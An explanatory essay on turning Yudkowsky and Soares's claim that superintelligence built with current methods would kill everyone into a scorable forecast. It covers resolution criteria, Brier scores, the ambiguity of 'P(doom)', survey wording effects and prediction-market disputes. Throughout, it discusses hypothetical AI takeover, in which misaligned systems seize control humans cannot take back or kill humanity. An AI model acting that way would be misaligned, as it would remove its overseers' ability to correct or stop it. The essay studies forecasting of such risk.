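# Turning "If Anyone Builds Superintelligence With Current Methods, Everyone Dies" Into a Forecast That Can Be Checked

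## What does the claim say, and what turns a claim into a forecast?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (Little, Brown and Company, September 2025), is a book about artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that outthinks every human. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of smarter-than-human AI for two decades, and Soares is its president. Their central claim is that if any company or group builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", with roughly today's understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and treated this claim as its thesis.

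It is hard to put a probability on the book's claim because it has no date and informed people use several of its words differently. Two readers who answer "80%" and "5%" may be answering different questions. Forecasters therefore restate a claim so that people who disagree about its truth would still agree on which observations settle it (researchers call this operationalizing the claim). They then assign probabilities and score them against what happens.

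### How literally the authors mean it

The book follows the claim with "We do not mean that as hyperbole," as quoted in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*. Some readers have taken this as a statement of certainty. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* says the book's authors believe that research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines, and that the machines will "inevitably" kill everyone.

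Yudkowsky and Soares reject that reading in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's companion website, where they explain that the title does not express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "Don't drink that, you'll die" at a friend who lifts a vial of poison. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend and leave them paralyzed from the neck down, but nobody would correct the shout for that reason. They describe the claim as holding "with very high probability".

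The two statements are consistent. The authors literally mean that every person would die, but they don't claim to be certain that this would happen. The difference matters a lot to a forecaster, because "will die" on its face is a probability of 1, while "very high" could be 0.9 or 0.995.

### The parts that need definitions

The first thing to define is the system. Kraus collects the book's differing descriptions of superintelligence, which include AI that exceeds "every human at almost every mental task" and AI "smarter than humanity collectively". A machine could meet the first description and still fall short of eight billion people working together with their laboratories and armies. Raymond Arnold, defending the book in *The title is reasonable*, instead defines "it" as AI smart enough to be confident of defeating humanity. Kraus lists "would misaligned AI actually succeed in overthrowing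 humanity?" among the questions the book leaves open. Arnold's definition moves most of that question into the claim's "if" clause, while the book's working definition, the first one quoted above, leaves it in the "then" clause.

The methods clause limits the claim to present techniques and present understanding. Arnold concedes that the book is slightly unclear here. He takes the clause to cover AI that engineers grow more than they craft, through training so opaque that they cannot make a decent guess at how powerful the next system will be. On his reading, someone who expects researchers to learn to see inside these systems well before anyone builds a superintelligence does not disagree with the book's claim, but expects its condition to go unmet. People also disagree about which methods count as "current".

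"Everyone" is a plain word, so the claim would be false if an AI kept some people alive. The authors discuss such futures, which they consider unlikely and, in most cases, catastrophically bad. Such a future would bear out much of their fear even though the claim would be false.

The sentence also lacks a deadline. It needs both a date by which someone builds the system and a period after that within which everyone dies. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to forecast the date, holding only that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". Soares came a little closer in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he restated the claim with its methods clause and spoke of building it "anytime soon". Without the period, the claim could be counted as correct simply because everyone now alive will be dead in about 120 years, whatever anyone builds.

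The claim also doesn't say what would cause the deaths, though the book's subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, leaves little doubt that it means AI. Read literally, the claim would come true if a superintelligence existed for ten years without harming anyone and then an asteroid killed everybody. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses the chess program Stockfish to illustrate why the mechanism is left open. A spectator can't predict which moves Stockfish will make against a human, but can easily predict who will win. A forecasting question can likewise require that AI cause the deaths without specifying how.

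### Warning, argument, prediction

People use the sentence for different purposes, and most of these purposes survive the vagueness perfectly well.

The poison vial example is a warning. Yudkowsky described the book in similar terms shortly before publication, telling Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening". A warning works if the friend puts the vial down, and then nobody finds out what the liquid would have done. A warning is also reasonable across a very wide range of probabilities. A one-in-ten chance that the vial holds poison is more than enough to justify shouting, so a listener cannot tell from the shout how likely the speaker thinks poison is.

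The claim is also the conclusion of an argument, which readers can examine before anyone builds a superintelligence. They can ask whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows. Kraus does this by asking how hard it is to align an AI (to give it the goals its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen in the world beforehand. A poor argument can have a true conclusion, so finding a flaw in the reasoning would not show that the claim is false.

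Whether a prediction is right depends only on what happens. Arnold imagines a book from the 1950s titled "Nuclear War would kill us all". From what he has since read about the chances of extinction, he thinks the book would have been incorrect, but he would not have thought its authors unreasonable. If a war had then killed most of humanity and spared some, few survivors would have complained about the warning, but the prediction would have failed. People can know that it failed only if they have agreed on what the title meant. Resolution criteria are the agreed, written rules for which events make a question resolve yes, which make it resolve no, and which close it without an answer.

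Without such rules, predictions tend to become unfalsifiable. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades scoring experts' forecasts, and *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how forecasters avoid being proved wrong. "This might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, depending on context. A forecaster whose prediction fails can also reply that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the vagueness of "might" by writing "will", but they give no deadline, so anyone defending the claim could still say that it will happen eventually. After a disaster, their critics could likewise maintain that the system responsible was not a superintelligence, or that its builders had moved beyond 2025 methods.

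### Probabilities and how to score them

The probability in such a forecast is a degree of belief, an idea that the philosopher Frank Ramsey pioneered in work published in 1931. It can't be measured as a frequency, because nobody can build superintelligence repeatedly and count how often everyone dies. A forecaster who answers "70%" is stating how strongly they expect the event, and another person with the same evidence might reasonably give a different number.

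Degrees of belief can still be checked if there are many of them. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and so on. Calibration alone is a modest achievement. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, gives the example of a forecaster who only ever answers 0.6 or 0.4. These forecasts may be perfectly calibrated, but they give a listener only "minor shades of 'maybe'". This forecaster lacks discrimination, the skill of giving much higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

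The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, combines the two. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract it from the forecast, and square the result. Lower is better. Take a forecast of 0.9:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

Someone who answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25. Tetlock's calibrated but timid forecaster averages 0.24, which is barely better, while a calibrated forecaster who uses only 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.09. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 0.134 and 0.179 for several AI forecasters.

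Tetlock stresses that the rule rewards honesty, and a line of algebra shows why. Suppose a person believes an event has probability p and reports q instead. The score that person should expect is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The reported number appears only in the first term on the right, and that term is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. Exaggerating in either direction therefore worsens the expected score, though perhaps only slightly. At the seminar, the political scientist Robert Axelrod remarked that an intelligence analyst who believes 95% has a career reason to announce 100%, because if she is right, she becomes the person everyone consults. By the formula, doing so adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to her expected Brier score. Other scoring rules that also reward honesty are far harsher. Tetlock warns that under some of them, a forecaster who answers 1 and is wrong can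 never recover. This is another reason to take the authors' gloss seriously and enter "very high probability" as a number below 1.

The book's claim concerns a single event, but calibration is measured over many forecasts. A forecaster's results on hundreds of other questions can give others some reason to listen, but the outcome of this one event alone could never show that "95%" was well calibrated.

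### Resolution criteria and the clairvoyance test

This arithmetic can't start until someone records the outcome as a 0 or a 1. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts, likens resolution criteria to a legal contract in its *FAQ*. If two careful readers interpret a question differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. The pooled forecast is also worse, because it averages answers to two different questions. A single undefined word can cause these problems. Metaculus gives the example of a question about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition" that didn't define the term. Researchers define ignition differently depending on the fusion method and on which energy inputs and outputs they count.

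A quick way to find such words is the clairvoyance test, which the decision analyst Ronald Howard described in 1988 as the clarity test. A question passes if a clairvoyant who could see every future newspaper and instrument reading could answer it without asking what it means. In his later teaching, Howard added that the clairvoyant knows everything but has no judgment. This makes the test strict, because the question's author can't leave hard cases to someone's good sense.

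Two examples from Metaculus illustrate the test. The question "When will the United States collapse?" fails because a clairvoyant who can see every future election, default and riot would still have to ask which of them amounts to collapse. A question about the score the United States will receive in the 2050 edition of *Freedom in the World*, a published report, passes because the clairvoyant only has to look up the number.

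The book's claim, as originally worded, fails the clairvoyant test. Suppose a company releases an AI that outperforms every scientist but can't do a few things any child can do. The company trained it partly with current methods and partly with a technique that hasn't been invented yet. Thirty years later, a pandemic of unknown origin kills all but a few thousand people. The clairvoyant knows every fact about this history and still can't answer yes or no, because the wording doesn't settle whether the AI was a superintelligence, whether the new technique takes it outside the methods clause, or whether the few thousand survivors or the thirty-year delay make the answer no.

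Rewording a claim to pass the test can make it less relevant. In the American example, a person who worries about collapse does not mainly want to know a score in an annual report. Tetlock describes this as a tradeoff between rigor and relevance, in which the questions that resolve cleanly tend to be small and the ones policymakers care about tend to be vague. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, find the tradeoff especially severe for threats to the whole species, where a rigorous answer to the most relevant question may take decades to arrive. A precise version of the book's claim will lose some of the intended meaning, and it should lose as little as possible.

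### Conditional questions

The book's claim is also conditional, so forecasters can pose it as a conditional question, which asks for the probability of one event assuming that another occurs. Metaculus illustrates the format with two questions, one asking whether it will rain tomorrow if it rains today, and the other asking whether it will rain tomorrow if it stays dry today. If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the "if dry" question, closing it without a yes or no and without scoring anyone. It scores the "if rain" question as usual once tomorrow's weather is known.

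The condition in the book's claim is that someone builds a superintelligence with current methods, and the outcome is that everyone dies. If nobody has built one by the deadline, the question is void and doesn't count for or against the claim. A forecaster can therefore give the claim a high probability while thinking superintelligence is a remote prospect, or a low probability while expecting it next year.

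A probability has to be quoted with its condition. Kraus recalls that Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. That figure is for one man and has no stated condition. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject written independently of the book, MIRI reports that its research leadership puts human extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. The condition here is about policy, so the estimate must allow for the chance that nobody manages to build a superintelligence even without such a response. If superintelligence is the only route to extinction that MIRI has in mind, its leaders' probability of extinction given that someone does build one, still without that response, must be the same or higher.

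## How can people with similar beliefs report very different probabilities?

Suppose a forecaster named Maya gives a 60% chance that someone builds a superintelligence by 2100. If someone does, she gives a 30% chance of AI takeover, meaning that AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back, whether or not humans survive. The 30% is an average. In a quarter of the futures where someone builds a superintelligence, she expects the builders to use today's methods, and there she puts takeover at 90%. In the other three quarters she puts it at 10%:

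$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30.$$

She also thinks a takeover would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, whichever methods the builders used. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume she sees no other way for AI to take over or cause human extinction.

If a friend asks Maya how likely an AI disaster is, she can truthfully give any of six answers:

| | AI takeover | Everyone dies |
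|---|---|---|
| All told | 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% | 0.18 × 0.5 = 9% |
| If someone builds a superintelligence | 30% | 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% |
| If someone builds one with today's methods | 90% | 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% |

The largest number is ten times the smallest, even though Maya's beliefs haven't changed. The book's claim corresponds to the 45%, so she thinks it is slightly more likely to be false than true. A listener might take her for a critic of the book after hearing only "9%", or for an ally after hearing only "90%".

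Her 9% also comes mostly from one unlikely scenario, in which someone builds a superintelligence with today's methods. She gives that scenario only a 15% chance (0.6 × 0.25), but it contributes 6.75 of the 9 percentage points. She can therefore believe, without contradiction, that extinction is unlikely and that building a superintelligence with today's methods would be reckless.

### What P(doom) leaves open

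People who discuss AI risk often ask each other for a "P(doom)", an informal name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. The term was circulating online by 2010 and became common after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It reached a much larger public in September 2026, when a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set several well-known figures side by side:

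- Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

Amodei's number is the highest, but it is for things going really badly, which could happen without everyone dying. Hinton's estimate, as Axios reports it, has no deadline. These figures alone are not enough to rank the forecasters by how much they fear extinction.

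Isaac King has urged people working to reduce AI risk to stop using the term P(doom). He and later critics have identified several things it leaves unspecified.

- "Doom" can mean that every human dies, that AI systems take control, or that humanity loses most of what it could have achieved. Some people expect AI to kill 99.999% of humanity but keep a few thousand alive for study, and so report a P(doom) of about zero.
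- Some people have the next five or ten years in mind, others this century, and others any time at all. Someone who thinks today's language models won't lead to superintelligence, but that whatever does will be hard to control, could give a low number for 2030 and a high one for 2100.
- Some count catastrophes from any cause, including nuclear war and climate change.
- The number may assume that someone builds a superintelligence, or it may include the chance that nobody does.
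- It may assume that governments and companies carry on as they are, or it may allow for them to respond to the danger.
- A person may report what their own reasoning implies, or what they believe after allowing for the fact that other informed people disagree.

Published research had the same problem. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run a large forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, says his team found that definitions in earlier work on AI risk ranged from people being annoyed about AI to AI causing human extinction. The team spent about six months writing detailed definitions before asking anyone for a forecast.

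The choice of outcome can reverse which group looks more pessimistic. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median superforecaster, someone chosen for an outstanding record on short-range questions, gave 70%. In Karger's earlier tournament, experts gave a 3% chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. The panels and dates differ, but anyone who called both outcomes "AI catastrophe" would get opposite answers about which group is more worried.

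Some critics say a low P(doom) can conceal a very bleak view of the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers extinction and also permanent, drastic losses of humanity's future potential. Suppose humans live comfortably in the Solar System forever, while AI systems with quite different values take the roughly four billion other galaxies that a civilization from Earth could reach. Many people wouldn't call this doom, but it can meet Bostrom's definition. Someone who expects something like it in most of the futures where humans survive can report a P(doom) of 20% and still put existential catastrophe at 90% or more. Listeners will probably take the 20% to mean an 80% chance that things go well.

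Others find it strange to call a flourishing Solar System doomed. Most people judge a future against what humanity has now, and few of them expected humanity to settle other galaxies. This is a reasonable complaint about Bostrom's term, but it doesn't help the listener who has misunderstood the 20%. The speaker could avoid this misunderstanding by giving separate probabilities for extinction and for survival without control.

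### Objections to the number, and a reply

Although some people credit Yudkowsky with inventing P(doom), he dislikes it. As early as 2008 he advised against using non-numerical reasoning to produce what look like numerical probabilities. He thinks people would learn more about each other's views by asking what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. That question is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify who would enforce the policy or how low the remaining risk must be for extinction to count as prevented.

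Another objection is that P(doom) treats human choices as something to predict rather than something people control. Some people think racing toward superintelligence would be so obviously dangerous that governments will stop it. They therefore give a low number, which wrongly suggests that they think the technology is safe. In Maya's table, the 9% would fall almost to zero if a treaty persuaded her that nobody would build a superintelligence this century, but the 45% would not change.

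Quoting such numbers also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose an expert guessing how many beans are in a jar would have written 5,000, but sees that someone else wrote 1,000 and writes 3,000 instead. The adjustment may well improve the expert's own guess. But if someone then averages the two guesses, the 1,000 counts once directly and again through the expert's adjustment. The same thing happens when someone averages the P(doom) estimates of people who read each other's before choosing their own.

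The usual reply is that people can define the term. "The chance that AI kills everyone within a generation of the first superintelligence" is short and removes most of the ambiguities above. Even without a definition, a number is usually more informative than "I'm worried about AI". When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark gave a figure above 90% and Ball gave one below 0.1%, so the audience could immediately see why they favored different policies.

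The reply works in conversation, where people can ask each other what they mean. It works less well when a number appears in a list without its definition. It also doesn't answer *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. That essay is about forecasts that already specify an outcome, human extinction from AI, and a deadline, and it argues that nobody has a reliable way to produce them.

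### How much wording moves the answers

Surveys can measure some of these effects by giving different people different versions of a question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025, is the largest attempt. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the survey in October 2023, and 2,778 AI researchers took part, about 15% of those contacted.

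Every participant was asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", roughly AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist. They then divided 100% probability among several possible long-run effects, including "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant in a large subset also received one of three more direct questions.

| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean |
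|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

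The third wording drew a median twice as high as the second, but it should never draw a higher probability, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. Judging by the spread of the answers, a gap as large as the one between the two means would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Grace's team had also found medians of 5% and 10% for the same two questions in 2022. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the group was. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine.

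The "extremely bad" wording should produce a higher mean than the direct questions, because it assumes that the machines exist and treats extinction as only one example of what qualifies. But its mean was much lower. People may have given lower answers because they had to divide 100% among good, neutral and bad futures.

The 100-year deadline made less difference. It left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance.

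Wording had a far larger effect on dates. When Grace's team asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, the pooled forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116. When the team asked about every task, the date was about 70 years earlier, although an occupation is arguably just a large task or a bundle of them. Maya's first number is a 60% chance that someone builds a superintelligence by 2100. A person might put that chance well below half if they imagined the automation of every occupation, but well above half if they imagined the automation of every task.

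Even so, individual answers to the same wording differed more than the average answers to different wordings did. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the second wording ran from 0% to 70%. Some of that spread may still come from interpretation, since the question has no deadline and the researchers had to decide what "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" includes.

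AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but its October 2025 FAQ described the results as "coming soon". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organizers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the second wording, with an added parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. Wording may have contributed to the gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject, they picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. Grace's team assigned its versions at random, so the smaller differences it found are better evidence about wording.

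The most extreme result comes from a survey of the public attached to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the forecasting tournament that Karger helped to run. A sample of 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the organizers first showed people from the same sample ten events with their odds:

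- a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2)
- dying from lightning (1 in 300,000)
- a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million)
- seven others

They then asked the participants to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The second figure is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

Better definitions would not have prevented this, because the outcome and the deadline were the same both times. Many participants probably believed something like "possible, but very unlikely" and had no number in mind until they saw the scale in the question. The organizers changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more. The examples lowered people's estimates, but asking for percentages may also have raised them.

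It is uncertain whether specialists would change their answers as much. Grace's team cites the result as a reason for caution about the averages in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, but expects researchers' expertise and quantitative training to reduce the effect. The team also notes that participants who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher probabilities, which suggests that a list of rare events wouldn't lower their answers drastically.

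### When equal numbers hide different beliefs

People with very different beliefs can also report the same probability, which is easier to miss because people rarely question agreement. Ben and Clara both put extinction from AI this century at 9%, the same as Maya. Ben is 90% sure that someone will build a superintelligence and gives a 10% chance that it would then kill everyone. Clara reverses the two numbers. She thinks superintelligence is probably more than a century away but would almost certainly kill everyone.

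| | Someone builds it | Everyone dies if so | Everyone dies, all told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Clara | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Maya | 60% | 15% | 9% |

Ben and Clara are 80 points apart on the conditional question, which is much closer to the book's claim, even though averaging the last column gives a perfect consensus of 9%. They will also respond differently to a breakthrough that makes superintelligence look imminent. It would hardly affect Ben's 9%, since he already expected superintelligence, but it could raise Clara's to nearly 90%.

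Forecasts can also agree because they draw on the same source. Kauk gave 241 large language models the exact text of the second wording in the AI Impacts survey. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates were between 3.5% and 15.8%. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have written, including published polls. If so, adding these answers to a poll of humans would count some of the same opinions twice.

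### Separating verbal from real disagreement

The philosopher David Chalmers described a test for such cases in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The two people stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree about anything. If they find a disagreement that was part of the original one, the dispute was at least partly about the world, but if they find nothing to disagree about, it was probably only about what the word means.

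Suppose Tom's P(doom) is 10% and Priya's is 50%. A friend asks them to stop using the word "doom" and instead give the chance that AI kills every human by 2100, and then the chance that AI systems take control by 2100 and humans can't take it back. If both answer 10% to the first question and 50% to the second, they agree about both outcomes, and Tom was using "doom" to mean the first while Priya meant the second. If Tom answers 10% to the first question but Priya answers 40%, then 30 of the 40 points between their original numbers reflect a real disagreement. Tom and Priya could also mean different things by "control", so the friend may need to replace that word too, for example by asking whether the world's governments would be able to shut the systems down.

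The test also exposes hidden disagreement. Ben and Clara need only answer the same question with "if someone builds it" added.

Some disagreements are about values rather than probabilities. Tom and Priya might assign the same probability to every possible future and still disagree about whether a comfortable life under AI control would be a tragedy. Tom might also accept the risk of such a life in exchange for cures to major diseases, while Priya might not.

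*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, estimates how often each kind of disagreement occurs. The researchers used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and early 2026. They paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different speaker. In the pairs whose conclusions contradicted each other, they used the models to look for the premises on which the two arguments differed. They counted a difference as a "root" if resolving the other differences wouldn't make it disappear.

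On average, 40.1% of the roots of disagreement between a pair of speakers were causal, meaning that they disagreed about what leads to what. Another 25.7% were forecasts, 19.0% were claims about present or past facts, 11.1% were values, and the remaining 4% or so were definitions. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether a serious failure would leave a second chance.

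The 4% is good evidence that experts who explain their reasoning at length mostly disagree about how AI will behave. It is much weaker evidence about disagreements over P(doom) figures, which people often exchange without any reasoning. Someone who only posts "20%" leaves out what kind of disaster they mean, which a guest's hour-long description of a takeover would make clear. The method may also miss some disagreements over words. Speakers left about 40% of the definitions in their arguments unstated, so the models had to infer them. The count excluded 18% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, because one person could have held both. Some of those speakers may have been talking past each other, and a shared definition can fix that.

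Differences in knowledge also play a part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned about catastrophe. Clearer wording would help if those experts had misread the questions, but not if they had never encountered the arguments or had found them weak. Shared definitions also did not produce agreement in Karger's tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters had four months to discuss the threats, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group materially changed the other's views.

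## How do forecasting platforms write questions that resolve cleanly?

Forecasting platforms have to apply resolution criteria to real events, often with money at stake. Good Judgment Open, like Metaculus, collects probabilities and scores them. Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Manifold runs similar markets with play money.

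### The parts of a question

Metaculus' *Question Template* has fields for a one-sentence title, a paragraph of context, resolution criteria, primary and secondary sources, and optional fine print. The context is for forecasters, and the platform normally ignores it when resolving the question.

Bosse and colleagues generated a set of questions that included one on whether the CDC, the US public health agency, would report at least 2,000 measles cases for 2025 by the end of that year. It has a threshold, a source and a deadline, but a careful reader could still ask whether a case that began in December but reached the CDC in January would count. Fine print is used to settle such details. Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, moderators also check that the headline makes neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than the criteria.

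Vague words in the headline often cause trouble. Polymarket once ran a market on whether Joe Biden would be "senile" during a debate. Nobody had defined the word or explained how to verify it, and the market settled 50–50, according to Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions*. Plainer words can fail too. Kalshi's customers traded more than $47.3 million on who would "perform" at the 2026 Super Bowl. Cardi B appeared briefly in the halftime show, dancing and mouthing lyrics. *It's Not on the House*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, describes the resulting argument over whether she had performed.

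Naming a source helps, but the author must decide whether the question is about the source or about the world. A question about measles, for example, could be about the CDC's case count or about the number of people who caught the disease, which is a different number. Metaculus assumes that authors want the true answer unless they specify otherwise, so if a source shuts down or proves unreliable, its administrators look for an equivalent. A question about the average price of a ransomware kit in 2022 relied on a Microsoft report, but that year's edition left the figure out. The administrators found no substitute and closed the question without an answer.

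A source can also change its methods. Metaculus gives the example of two estimates of the homicide rate in 2021, 5.0 and 5.8 per 100,000 people. If a website switched from the lower estimate to the higher one, the homicide rate would appear to rise by 16%. If the change is large and the question has no rule for it, administrators generally use figures from the old method or a similar source, and annul the question if they can find neither.

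Dates need the same care. Metaculus asks for absolute dates, because readers may struggle to interpret "in the next 100 years" a decade after someone wrote it. "Before June 30" means before June 30 begins in Coordinated Universal Time. Even a clear deadline doesn't help if nobody knows exactly when the event happened. Traders put more than $115 million into a Polymarket contract on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader by February 28, 2026. Three days after the deadline, they were still arguing over the timeline of the attack, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026).

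A good question also has a practical route to both answers. One Metaculus question asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. Some had probably done so in February, but the evidence was too poor to confirm the number. Administrators could not simply leave the question open. If more troops came later, it would resolve yes, but if none came, the doubt about February would prevent a no. A forecaster who noticed this could safely answer 99%, because an unresolved question costs nothing. (A question about everyone dying is lopsided in the opposite direction, since nobody would be left to record a yes.)

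Metaculus closed the Kyiv question as "ambiguous", its label for cases where the facts are unclear. It now annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question is faulty. For example, one question was whether Russia would order a "general mobilization" by January 2023, but Russia ordered a partial one, which the criteria didn't properly cover.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* also exclude any question that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they judge it important enough to justify the effort.

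### The letter and the spirit

According to Polymarket's *How are markets clarified*, a market's title describes it, but the rules determine how it resolves. This policy is sensible, but someone whose prediction is correct as the title words it can still lose if the rules define the outcome differently.

A comment on the essay *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes how this happened on Kalshi, in a market titled "Will student loan debt be forgiven?" The rules carefully defined broad-based debt relief. They also required that relief come through a law or an executive order, which seemed harmless until the Biden administration announced its 2022 plan by another route. People who had bet on forgiveness lost real money. (The Supreme Court struck the plan down in 2023, so "forgiven" needed a definition as well.)

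*Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls such questions "misaligned", meaning that their literal wording doesn't match what they were meant to ask. The mismatch is small when media reports decide a question about who won a presidential election, because the reports are almost always right. It can be much larger for terms such as "AGI", where people may cite a forecast about Metaculus's particular criteria as a forecast about human-level AI in general.

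People who read only the headline and people who read the full rules are then answering different questions, so their pooled forecast is misleading. Suppose ten people forecast the student debt question. Six answer the headline and give 80%, while four have noticed the clause about laws and executive orders and give 20%. The average is 56%. If two of the six then read the rules and switch to 20%, the average drops to 44%, although nobody has learned anything about student debt. An unweighted median would drop further, from 80% to 20%. The median Metaculus publishes gives recent forecasts more weight.

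This also distorts the scores. If relief comes by some third route, the question resolves no. Headline readers then get a Brier score of 0.64 and fine-print readers get 0.04, even if all ten expected the same policy, so the scores mostly reflect who read the rules.

The two numbers would have been useful if the platform had asked for them separately, because together they imply a 60% chance of relief that doesn't come through a law or an executive order. Once they are pooled, nobody can tell which forecaster answered which question.

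### Two disputes on Polymarket

In 2026 Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a permanent peace deal, each with its own deadline. Accrue's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?* reproduces the rules, which required the agreement to indicate explicitly that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or to use equivalent language. Explicitly temporary agreements, such as an extension to the two-week ceasefire announced on April 7, didn't count.

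The largest argument was over the contract with a June 15 deadline. On June 14 Donald Trump wrote that the deal was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalized a memorandum of understanding. Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?* reports that the memorandum declared an "immediate and permanent end to military operations" but also committed both countries to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days, so bettors on both sides could quote it. Those who had bet on "no" added that there was no formal signing until June 17. But the rules also accepted unequivocal public confirmation by both governments.

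Polymarket sends contested markets to UMA, a system where holders of a crypto token vote in proportion to the tokens they have staked. On June 17, with voting still open, more than 99% of the votes were for "yes", according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). The same day, Trump told reporters that if he didn't like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them". The market resolved yes. Trading volume had reached $177.37 million on the June 15 contract and $478.91 million across all the deadlines. The money at risk was smaller, because volume counts a contract each time it changes hands.

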